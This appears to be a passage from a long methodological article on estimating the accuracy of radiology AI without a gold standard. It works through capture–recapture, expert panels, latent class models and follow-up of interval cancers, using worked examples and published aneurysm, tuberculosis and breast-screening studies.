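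There is some direct evidence that readers' errors overlap. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested software for detecting neck fractures on roughly 325 CT scans. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 of the scans. The AI missed 7 of the 14 fractures on those 25 scans, nearly half of its 15 misses overall, so the fractures that divided the radiologists were hard for the software too.

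In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the 8 cancers that the AI missed averaged about 10 mm, compared with 16 mm for the 15 that at least one human first reader missed. This suggests that the AI and human readers don't miss all the same cancers. But screening had detected all 95 cancers in the study, so it can't show what everyone missed.

The formula can also overestimate missed disease. In *Worthwhile or Not*, neuroradiologists separately read routine brain MRIs for aneurysms to provide a reference standard. Of the 35 findings they rated 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, the AI and the original report had both found three, the AI alone 29, and the report alone one. Capture–recapture predicts that both missed about 10 more, but the reference reading found two. However, an overlap of three is too small for a reliable prediction, and the neuroradiologists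 may also have missed some aneurysms.

Capture–recapture is least suitable when radiologists have seen the AI's output. For the Northwell embolism study described earlier, the formula gives 26 × 483 / 2,717, or about 5 missed clots among the 29,065 scans that both the radiologist and the AI read as negative. But the AI found only 26 clots that the radiologists missed, partly because its flags had alerted them to others, which lowers the estimate.

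Li, Chu and Nie explain in *A two-stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests* that the disease rate among people with two negative tests can't be identified without additional assumptions, so more elaborate statistics alone can't recover it. Different assumptions can fit the observed data equally well and still give very different estimates.

*A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the assumptions matter. It analyzes a study in which 5,727 people took two stool tests for bowel cancer and large growths. Doctors found disease in 29 of the 367 people with at least one positive test and did not examine the other 5,360. Liu and colleagues estimated the share of all disease that at least one of the tests had detected, using different prior assumptions about each test's sensitivity.

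| Assumed sensitivity of each test | Share of disease found by the two tests (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 52% (3 to 99%) |
| At least 10% | 40% (17 to 83%) |
| At least 50% for one and 60% for the other | 81% (65 to 96%) |
| At least 80% | 95% (86 to 99%) |

Under the first assumption, there would be about 27 missed cases in addition to the 29 known ones. Under the last, there would be fewer than two. The interval in the last row is narrow mainly because both tests were assumed to be good.

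### The Northwell aneurysm study

In September 2026, researchers at Northwell Health published a study that suits capture–recapture better than their embolism study. They used Aidoc's software to look for aneurysms on 3,856 CT angiograms of the brain. The radiologists read the scans without access to the AI's results, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026).

The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the radiologists 71.8%. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, reports that the AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists missed and the radiologists found 30 that the AI missed. The only number found by both that fits these figures is 110. That makes 195 confirmed cases, of which the AI found 165 and the radiologists 140. The positive predictive values reported for the AI (78.2%) and the radiologists (92.7%) then imply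 this table:

| | Radiologist positive | Radiologist negative |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 110, all counted as aneurysms | 101, of which 55 were aneurysms |
| **AI negative** | 41, of which 30 were aneurysms | 3,604, none counted as aneurysms |

The published sensitivities therefore assume that none of the 3,604 double-negative scans were from patients with the disease. If the readers' errors were independent, the estimated number of missed cases among these scans would be 55 × 30 / 110, or 15. The AI's sensitivity would then fall to 79% and the radiologists' to 67%. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 15 is about 5 to 25, but this accounts only for chance, not for any dependence between the readers' errors.

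The true number is probably higher than 15, because small aneurysms are hard for both the radiologist and the AI to see. The lead researcher told Medical News Today that most of the aneurysms only the AI found were small. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions*, cites evidence that CT angiography may miss up to 21.6% of aneurysms, with a particularly high rate for small ones.

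Mixing easy and difficult cases can hide many shared misses even if the readers' errors are independent within each group. The following split between large and small aneurysms is invented, but its totals match the study's:

| | Both | AI only | Radiologists only | Estimated shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aneurysms | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Small aneurysms | 20 | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |
| All, calculated together | 110 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

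Calculating the two groups separately gives an estimate of about 63 shared misses, four times as many as the combined figures give. The researchers could do this calculation with the real sizes of the aneurysms they confirmed. The estimate would still be too low if some small aneurysms were harder to detect than others, for example because they lay next to bone.

Catheter angiography could settle whether a patient has an aneurysm, but it is invasive and doctors don't use it for screening, as AuntMinnie's *AI model can detect, segment cerebral aneurysms on CTA* notes. Expert re-reading is more practical. A random sample of 1,000 of the 3,604 double-negative scans would contain about 4 aneurysms if there were 15 shared misses and about 17 if there were 63, so re-reading that sample would probably show which estimate was closer. It would still miss aneurysms that are invisible on CT.

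### Comparisons that don't depend on shared misses

The ratio of the two sensitivities is the same however many aneurysms both readers missed. Each sensitivity is a count of detected aneurysms divided by the same unknown total, so the total cancels:

AI sensitivity / radiologists' sensitivity = 165 / 140 = 1.18.

The AI therefore found 18% more of the aneurysms than the radiologists did, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 33%. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, showed that evaluators can estimate this ratio without bias if they verify everyone who is positive on either test. The difference between the sensitivities does change:

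| Shared misses | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 84.6% | 71.8% | 1.18 | 12.8 points |
| 15 (independent errors) | 78.6% | 66.7% | 1.18 | 11.9 points |
| 63 (invented split by size) | 64.0% | 54.3% | 1.18 | 9.7 points |

The comparison of miss rates changes more. In the published numbers, the AI missed 30 aneurysms and the radiologists missed 55, so the AI seems to have missed just over half as many. If both also missed another 63, the totals would be 93 for the AI and 118 for the radiologists, and the AI would have missed 79% as many.

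The reported 39% increase in detection also remains valid, because it is the 55 additional aneurysms divided by the 140 that the radiologists found. But it doesn't show what share of all aneurysms the radiologists and the AI found together. If only known cases are counted, their combined sensitivity is 100% by definition. It would be 93% if both missed the same 15 aneurysms, and 76% if both missed the same 63.

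AuntMinnie's *AANS* describes a second, similar comparison, using different software, from RapidAI, on 11,694 CT angiograms. Reviewers examined the 1,206 scans on which the radiologists, the software or both had reported a possible aneurysm, and confirmed 524 cases. The software had found 460 and the radiologists 372, a ratio of 1.24. If the radiologists had not seen the software's results, capture–recapture would add about 32 cases that both missed and lower the software's sensitivity from 88% to 83%.

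Chock and colleagues show that the ratio of false-positive rates can be estimated in the same way. At Northwell, the AI raised 46 false alarms and the radiologists 11, a ratio of 4.2. Errors among the 110 scans that both readers called positive can change this ratio substantially. If 10 of those scans were false alarms, the ratio would fall to 2.7, while the ratio of sensitivities would rise only from 1.18 to 1.19.

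Hospitals can also weigh extra false alarms against extra detections. The AI found 25 more aneurysms than the radiologists and raised 35 more false alarms, or 1.4 extra false alarms per extra aneurysm. For a hospital that adds the AI to its radiologists' readings, the relevant figures are the 55 aneurysms and 46 false alarms that came from the AI alone.

Chock and colleagues caution that this trade-off depends on prevalence and applies only to the population studied. At Northwell, the AI alone found 18 aneurysms and raised 7 false alarms among inpatients, but among outpatients it found only 4 aneurysms and raised more than 4 false alarms.

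## Expert panels, combined tests and statistical models without a gold standard

The ratio of two sensitivities shows which reader finds more disease, but not how much disease either one misses. To estimate that without a definitive test, or "gold standard", evaluators can ask a panel of experts for the diagnosis, combine several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, or use a statistical model that treats the diagnosis as unknown. All three work better when the experts or tests make mistakes on different patients rather than the same ones.

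### Votes and discussions

A panel can take a majority vote of separate readings, or its members can discuss the image until they agree. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. They set up two panels with no members in common, and three radiologists from each panel read every image separately. The radiologists then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing, which made it harder for one forceful member to dominate.

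The table shows how well the two panels agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority vote | Positive if any member says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
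| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best method depends on why radiologists disagree. Fractures are easy to overlook but easy to confirm once pointed out, so radiologists almost always settled on "present" for disputed fractures. For fluid in the lung, they mostly disagreed about how much haziness should count, and discussion helped. Discussion did little for most other findings.

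Discussion settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds, but the panels did not always settle them the same way. In one case of suspected air around the lung, they reached opposite conclusions. For every finding except fractures, the second panel also marked 25 to 66 more images as positive than the first, so an AI's measured accuracy would have depended on which panel judged it. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right.

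### Why more agreement is not more truth

Panel members may agree and still be wrong. Suppose three radiologists in the imaginary hospital, each with a sensitivity of 90%, decide every diagnosis by majority vote. Their errors could be independent, or they could fall mostly on the same patients. In the second case, all three miss the same 800 of the 10,000 clots, and each independently misses another 200.

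| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clots that one radiologist misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clots that the panel misses | 280 | 813 |
| Clots on which two such panels disagree | 544 | 26 |

With shared errors, the panels agree far more often and miss almost three times as many clots. Adding members or having them discuss the cases would not help find clots that everyone misses. If the AI misses the same 800 clots and 200 others, its sensitivity against this panel is about 98% instead of the true 90%.

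### Combining tests under a fixed rule

A composite reference standard combines the results of several imperfect tests using a rule chosen in advance, such as "positive if any test is positive". In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) point out that leaving out the index test avoids incorporation bias.

If two tests make independent errors, counting a patient as diseased when either is positive gives

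sensitivity = 1 − (1−Se₁)(1−Se₂), specificity = Sp₁·Sp₂.

Requiring both to be positive gives

sensitivity = Se₁·Se₂, specificity = 1 − (1−Sp₁)(1−Sp₂).

The lenient rule therefore detects more disease but raises more false alarms than the strict rule. Suppose the hospital combines the radiologist's report with a different kind of test that has 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity and errors unrelated to either reader's. The AI's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 98%.

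| A patient has a clot if | Sensitivity / specificity of the reference | AI's measured sensitivity / specificity, independent-errors example | AI's measured sensitivity / specificity, shared-errors example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is positive | 90% / 99% | 82.0% / 97.0% | 96.0% / 98.6% |
| Either is positive | 98% / 94.1% | 58.9% / 97.8% | 64.1% / 98.7% |
| Both are positive | 72% / 99.95% | 89.5% / 95.3% | 97.7% / 96.0% |

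The lenient rule labels 5,355 healthy patients as having a clot, and the AI appears to miss nearly all of them. The strict rule leaves out 2,800 real clots, so the AI's correct flags on them count as false positives. When errors are independent, evaluators could get close to the true values by using the strict rule to estimate sensitivity and the lenient rule to estimate specificity. In the shared-errors example, the strict rule still overstates sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points, because the second test can't add back the clots that the radiologist missed.

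Rules that combine more tests can also fail. Researchers evaluating chlamydia tests often counted a person as infected if at least two of four comparison tests were positive, and some of their results appeared in FDA-approved package inserts. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) tested this rule on simulated data. In a series of scenarios, none of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity contained the true value, and the estimates changed markedly with prevalence.

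### Latent class models

A latent class model treats disease as an unobserved, or latent, property and estimates it from the pattern of answers. For the AI and the radiologist, the simplest version assumes that

P(both positive) = p·SeA·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpA)(1−SpR),

with similar equations for the other three combinations. A computer then searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the observed counts. No reader has to serve as the truth. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, had already noted that using a physician's diagnosis that way is unfair to a computer.

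With two readers and one group of patients, the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The data consist of four counts, but only three are free to vary because the total is fixed. Many solutions therefore fit perfectly. These three all reproduce the counts in the independent-errors example:

| | Prevalence | AI's sensitivity / specificity | Radiologist's sensitivity / specificity |
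|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10% | 90% / 98% | 90% / 99% |
| Nobody raises false alarms | 13.2% | 82.0% / 100% | 75.2% / 100% |
| Nobody misses a clot | 8.1% | 100% / 97.0% | 100% / 98.0% |

Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations with different prevalences. If each test is equally accurate in both, the second population adds three free counts but only one unknown, its prevalence, for a total of six free counts and six unknowns. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated sensitivities were 96.6% and 96.9%, close to the 97.0% and 96.7% found in patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study.

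For a clot detector, the populations might be inpatients and outpatients. But if outpatients tend to have smaller clots, the AI won't be equally sensitive in both groups. The method also assumes independent errors, but two readings of the same scan rarely have them. In the shared-errors example, the AI and the radiologist each have a true sensitivity of 90%. If two hospitals both had that error pattern, the method would estimate sensitivities of 97.8% for the AI and 97.9% for the radiologist, whatever the prevalence at each hospital.

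### Three readers and a failed test

Adding a third reader also makes the number of unknowns equal the number of free counts from the eight possible patterns of answers, at seven each. But this leaves no spare data for checking the assumption of independence. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) used 666 sets of results from three hearing tests to show what can go wrong. They had a gold standard, so they could compare the model's estimates with the true values.

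| | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |

The model overstated every sensitivity and specificity. It attributes all agreement between tests to the disease, so tests that make the same mistakes look accurate. Pepe and Janes caution strongly against using the method with only three tests.

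Four readers give 15 free counts for nine unknowns, so the model can include some correlation, but choosing the right correlations is hard. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of them with linked errors, under 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence and accuracy. The usual statistical checks did not reliably identify which tests were linked. Pepe and Janes cite work in which different assumptions about the correlations gave very different accuracy estimates from the same data.

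### What extra assumptions can repair

Evaluators can add covariance terms to the model, like the cD and cH introduced earlier, to allow for shared errors. In the two-hospital calculation above, the AI's estimated sensitivity depends on the value they choose for cD:

| Assumed cD | AI's estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 97.8% |
| 0.035 | 94.1% |
| 0.07 (true value) | 90.0% |
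| 0.10 | 86.2% |

The right value removes the error, but all four rows fit the data equally well. A Bayesian analysis replaces the single value with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. This helps if the prior comes from good evidence, such as a smaller study in which patients had a definitive test. Otherwise the result may mostly reflect the evaluators' guess, as in the bowel cancer analysis described earlier.

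Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they simulated five tests, one of which made errors independently of the rest. An evaluation with an AI and two radiologists provides much less information.

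A larger sample does not correct the bias from wrongly assuming that tests make errors independently. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated five tests for childhood tuberculosis, several of them with linked errors. Increasing the number of patients from 2,000 to 5,000 barely changed the bias of the model that assumed independence, but substantially reduced the bias of models with the correct links. With 2,000 patients, even the true model overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points.

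### Latent class models applied to imaging AI

Researchers have used these models to evaluate AI that looks for tuberculosis on children's chest X-rays. Laboratory tests miss many infected children because the children's samples contain few bacteria. Edem, Nkereuwem and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of CAD4TB (Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis) on paediatric chest radiographs*, studied 724 Gambian children, 58 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The AI flagged 11 of the 58, a sensitivity of 19%. A latent class model that combined the AI with two laboratory tests estimated the AI's sensitivity at 43% if all errors were independent, and at 50% if errors could be correlated between the two laboratory tests, which used the same sputum sample.

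Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the counts. The AI flagged only 17 of the 724 children. Even if all 17 had tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 50% would mean only about 34 children had the disease, although 58 had a positive laboratory test. If the model covered the same children, it must in effect have treated many confirmed cases as false positives, or its priors must have raised the estimate. Its latent class may therefore differ from tuberculosis as doctors define it.

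A 2026 preprint, *Validation of a Paediatric-Optimized Computer-Aided Detection System for Tuberculosis*, used the same approach for another program, qXR, on 932 Gambian children.

| How the researchers estimated qXR's accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests as the reference | 54% | 82% |
| Clinical diagnosis as the reference | 41% | 87% |
| Latent class model, independent errors | 79% | 82% |
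| Latent class model, some shared errors | 89% | 82% |

The last model allowed for errors shared by the AI and an expert radiologist, and for errors shared by two laboratory tests. Allowing for shared errors between two readers of the same image would normally lower their estimated accuracy, so the 10-point increase probably came from allowing for them between the laboratory tests. The researchers concluded that conventional reference standards probably understate the AI's performance. That is plausible, but the AI's sensitivity remains very uncertain because estimates range from 41% to 89% depending on the method.

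*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimated how often an AI that analyzes microscope images of breast tumors would agree with a new, similarly qualified reader, without trying to estimate the truth. Five readers had examined the images both with and without suggestions from a different program. The AI's observed agreement with them was about 55% in both conditions. The estimate for readers without suggestions ranged from 42 to 65% depending on the modeling assumptions, while the difference between the two conditions stayed near zero in many analyses. As with shared misses, the comparison was more reliable than the absolute figures, although the images came from only five patients.

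### Lung cancers confirmed by pathology

In a Korean study, *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested panels and a latent class model against a gold standard. They selected chest X-rays from 50 patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and 50 people with a normal chest CT. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays independently, and the researchers used these readings to build five reference standards. Another ten radiologists then read the same X-rays without AI and, a month later, with a commercial nodule detector.

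All the figures below are sensitivity / specificity, in percent.

| Reference standard | Its own accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | – | 66.4 / 94.2 | 72.8 / 97.7 | 82.6 / 100 |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2 / 94.2 | 77.3 / 88.2 | 80.7 / 88.8 | 87.0 / 86.6 |
| Majority of seven | 68.8 / 100 | 83.8 / 87.9 | 86.6 / 87.3 | 94.6 / 85.5 |
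| Two experts after discussion | 62.2 / 100 | 84.6 / 84.7 | 88.5 / 85.0 | 97.5 / 83.5 |
| Three experts after discussion | 60.4 / 98.2 | 84.8 / 84.9 | 88.5 / 85.2 | 94.1 / 82.1 |
| Latent class model of ten experts | 72.6 / 100 | 83.2 / 89.6 | 88.3 / 90.8 | 97.4 / 90.0 |

Every expert-based standard overstated sensitivity and understated specificity for both the radiologists and the AI. The AI had no false positives when judged against pathology and CT, so every false positive under the experts' labels was a real cancer that the experts had missed.

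The latent class model came closest to the gold standard but still missed more than a quarter of the cancers, which corresponds to about 14 of 50. The AI flagged about 35 of the 36 cancers that the model identified but only 6 of the 14 that it missed, so the AI's errors overlapped heavily with the experts'. Huh and colleagues suggest that the experts and the other radiologists tended to find only clearly visible nodules, and that the AI had learned from X-rays in which experts could see the cancer.

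Increasing the panel from three experts to nine raised the share of cancers found by majority vote only from 65.3% to 68.0%. If each expert had found about 66%, as the radiologists in the reading test did, and their errors had been independent, a vote of nine would have found about 85%. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray. The two discussion groups had the lowest sensitivities, but they consisted of different experts from different hospitals, so this doesn't show that discussion is worse than voting.

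The expert standards also understated the AI's benefit. With pathology and CT as the reference, the AI raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5. With the majority vote as the reference, sensitivity rose by 2.8 points and specificity fell by 0.6. With the latent class model, sensitivity rose by 5.1 points and specificity by 1.2.

The ranking of the expert standards is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. The interval for the latent class model's sensitivity is less than 2 points either way, but it seems to describe an average over repeated resampling. With 50 cancers, the margin of error should be about 12 points, and the model's lead over the most experienced expert is about one patient. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, since all five standards erred in the same direction, often by more than 10 points.

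### Bounds instead of a single estimate

If evaluators know roughly how accurate the reference standard is, they can calculate a range for the AI's accuracy without assuming anything about shared errors. Suppose they know that the radiologist in the independent-errors example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Of the 9,900 positive reports, 900 are false alarms. The radiologist missed 1,000 clots, and the AI flagged 8,118 of the scans with positive reports.

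At worst, those 8,118 scans include all 900 false alarms, and the AI found none of the 1,000 missed clots. Its sensitivity is then 7,218 / 10,000, or 72%. At best, all 8,118 scans show clots and the AI also found all 1,000 that the radiologist missed, so its sensitivity is 91%.

| What evaluators know about the radiologist | AI's possible sensitivity, independent-errors example | AI's possible sensitivity, shared-errors example |
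|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 72 to 91% | 86 to 100% |
| Sensitivity 85 to 95%, specificity 98.5 to 99.5% | 67 to 96% | 81 to 100% |

The true value of 90% lies within all four ranges. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds of this kind, along with confidence sets that also account for chance. For a rapid COVID-19 test, the bounds were narrow enough to be very informative. They are less useful for the clot detector, but their width shows how much of a more precise estimate would come from assumptions about shared errors.

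### Scoring indeterminate cases

Any of these reference standards can leave some patients without a clear diagnosis. As with hedged reports, evaluators can exclude these patients or count them all one way, but they can also give each a probability of disease. In the tuberculosis study by Edem and colleagues, 145 children had "unconfirmed" tuberculosis, meaning that doctors treated them for the disease without laboratory proof. The AI flagged three of them. The main analysis counted all 145 as negative, but the published counts allow the other calculations:

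| Treatment of the 145 children | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 19.0% | 99.4% |
| Counted as healthy | 19.0% | 99.1% |
| Counted as having tuberculosis | 6.9% | 99.4% |
| Counted as half a case each | 9.6% | 99.2% |

Excluding cases gives the highest figures here. It can also change the mix of patients, as in the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, which left out 23 of 50 images.

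Counting all the indeterminate cases as diseased, and then all as disease-free, can miss the full range of possible results. The AI's sensitivity would be highest, at 23% (14 of 61), if the three indeterminate cases it flagged had tuberculosis and the other 142 did not. It would be lowest, at 5.5% (11 of 200), if the 142 children had tuberculosis and the three did not. Reporting both extremes shows how much the estimate depends on the indeterminate cases.

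Probabilities use more of the available information. If wᵢ is patient i's probability of disease, then

sensitivity = (sum of wᵢ over flagged patients) / (sum of wᵢ over all patients).

Pepe and Janes show that latent class estimates also have this form, and that they are valid if the probabilities are valid, which they were not in the hearing data. The model estimated a 99% chance of impairment for people who were positive on all three tests, but only 63% were impaired. For people who were negative on all three, it estimated a chance of less than 1%, but 23% were impaired.

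Probabilities that are correct on average can still give the wrong sensitivity if they don't take the AI's result into account. Suppose a panel can't decide on 40 scans, 20 of which show a clot, and gives each a probability of 50%. The AI flags 18 of the scans with a clot and 2 of the scans without one. Its sensitivity on these scans is 90%, but the formula gives 10 / 20, or 50%, because it treats flagged and unflagged scans as equally likely to show a clot. To correct this, evaluators would need to estimate a separate probability for each group, for example by giving a definitive test to a random sample of patients from each.

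## Using later diagnoses and patient outcomes as the reference

When experts can't tell whether a scan shows disease, the answer may become clear later, because patients with untreated disease often get worse and see a doctor again. Evaluators can link every scan, including the negative ones, to later medical records and count the diagnoses made within a set period, called the follow-up window. In the simplest version, a patient with a diagnosis inside the window counts as having had the disease on the day of the scan, and everyone else counts as healthy.

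This method covers double-negative scans with little extra work, since a computer can match 88,000 patients to a disease registry almost as easily as 1,000. It also doesn't depend on what experts can see in the original image. But it is a form of differential verification, because only patients with positive scans get further tests right away.

### How the window changes the result

A short follow-up window misses slow-growing disease, while a long one includes disease that began after the scan, which no reader could have found. Patients with disease count as healthy if they move away, get treatment at a hospital whose records aren't included, or never develop symptoms, as with a small lung clot that dissolves by itself.

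Suppose experts correctly diagnose every scan in the imaginary hospital that the radiologist or the AI called positive, and evaluators use later records for the double-negative scans. With invented rates for each window, the results are:

| Window | Shared misses that come to light | Healthy double-negative patients who develop a new clot | AI's measured sensitivity, independent-errors example | AI's measured sensitivity, shared-errors example |
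|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | – | – | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| 30 days | 30% | 0.05% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 months | 60% | 0.2% | 88.8% | 91.3% |
| 1 year | 70% | 1% | 83.0% | 84.6% |

In the shared-errors example, where the true sensitivity is 90%, three months of follow-up removes most of the overestimate, which a review of discordant scans can't do. After a year, the new clots outnumber the shared misses that have been found (880 to 560), and the AI looks worse than it is. The measured value is exactly right only if the number of new clots equals the number of missed clots that were never found.

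### Cancers found between screening rounds

Breast screening suits this method because programs invite the same women at fixed intervals, and many programs can consult a cancer registry. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next scheduled one. Which cancers count therefore depends on the program's screening interval. A cancer diagnosed 30 months after a negative mammogram is an interval cancer in the UK, which screens every three years, but not in Norway, which screens every two.

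Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on old scans from 115,973 women in the UK, with 39 months of follow-up. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Cancers included | Number | Flagged by the AI | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
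| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | 884 | 72.9% |
| Also cancers found at the next round | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

The choice of which cancers to count can also reverse the ranking of the AI and the radiologists. Human readers had decided which women to call back, so if only cancers found at screening count, their final decision has a sensitivity of about 100% by definition, and the AI's is 9 points lower. When all 2,001 cancers count, the AI was more sensitive than both that final decision and the first reader alone (43.7%).

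The 54.1% probably understates how well the AI reads mammograms, since some of the 789 next-round cancers would not yet have existed. But some flags may have been right by coincidence. The AI flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, so it would have flagged about 64 of the 1,125 later cancers by chance, compared with the 282 it did flag. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% but the exact lesion in only 58%. Counting only marks on the exact lesion would lower the share of interval cancers it detected from 25% to about 15%.

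Re-reading the earlier mammograms helps estimate how many interval cancers a reader could have found. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists re-examined the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had later appeared. They found obvious signs in 8 cases, subtle signs in 10, nonspecific signs in 9 and nothing that warranted a recall in 19. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the screening. The AI had marked the right place in only one of the 19, so this small sample offers little evidence that it could detect what the radiologists couldn't.

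Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of 119 cases (69%) in a Swiss program. The share of cases that reviewers consider missed varies with the review method, from 4 to 40% in a systematic review that Moshina and colleagues cite.

A cancer that was already present but invisible on the mammogram should count as a miss in an estimate of mammography's sensitivity, because the test failed to detect it. But neither the radiologist nor the AI made a reading error, so whether to count it as a miss depends on what the study is measuring.

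Evaluators also need to decide when a woman counts as healthy. For a review of negative mammograms with high AI scores, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* required two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up for interval cancers. This strict rule makes an early cancer less likely to be counted as a false alarm, but it restricts the study to women who keep attending. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues also excluded women with neither a later screening nor a cancer diagnosis, and acknowledge that this may have removed women who couldn't attend regularly for social or economic reasons. Because they found that local records of interval cancers could be incomplete, they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

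Follow-up is also slow. When the same researchers ran the AI silently on new mammograms at 12 sites, they had no long-term outcomes to check it against, so they monitored how many women it would have recalled. The rates were 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers raised the AI's recall threshold after about two weeks, years before they could have used interval cancers to check that decision.

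### What AI screening studies have counted

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Sossavi and colleagues report that seven studies linked negative screens to a cancer registry and six counted only cancers found at screening, but they state elsewhere that 11 included interval cancers, so the exact split is uncertain. They call verification bias the main limitation of this research.

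On average, screening with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as screening without it (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). As in the aneurysm studies described earlier, this ratio doesn't depend on how many cancers both kinds of screening missed. But in nine of the 13 studies, researchers ran the AI on old mammograms after human readers had decided whom to recall. If the AI flagged a cancer that the readers had overlooked, nobody examined the woman at the time, and without a registry the flag counts as a false alarm. A study of this kind without a registry can therefore show that the AI would have missed cancers the readers found, but it can't show that the AI would have found more.

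A Norwegian study used both kinds of reference. According to an editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, its researchers evaluated an AI on 30,724 examinations using both screen-detected and interval cancers. They also estimated that using the AI to choose which scans radiologists read could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The 2.7% counts only losses and leaves out any interval cancers the new workflow might have caught.

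### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, which avoided many of these problems. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's interval cancers.

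There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The 12% reduction that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights could easily be due to chance.

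Randomization helps even though nobody knows which women had a cancer at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the numbers of existing cancers should be similar, and so should the numbers of new cancers and of women who move away. Let M be the number of cancers missed at screening, s the share of them that appear within the window, and N the number of new cancers that appear. Then

interval cancers = s·M + N.

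If s and N are the same in both groups, N cancels when we subtract one group's interval cancers from the other's. The difference is s times the difference in missed cancers, so new cancers don't bias the comparison.

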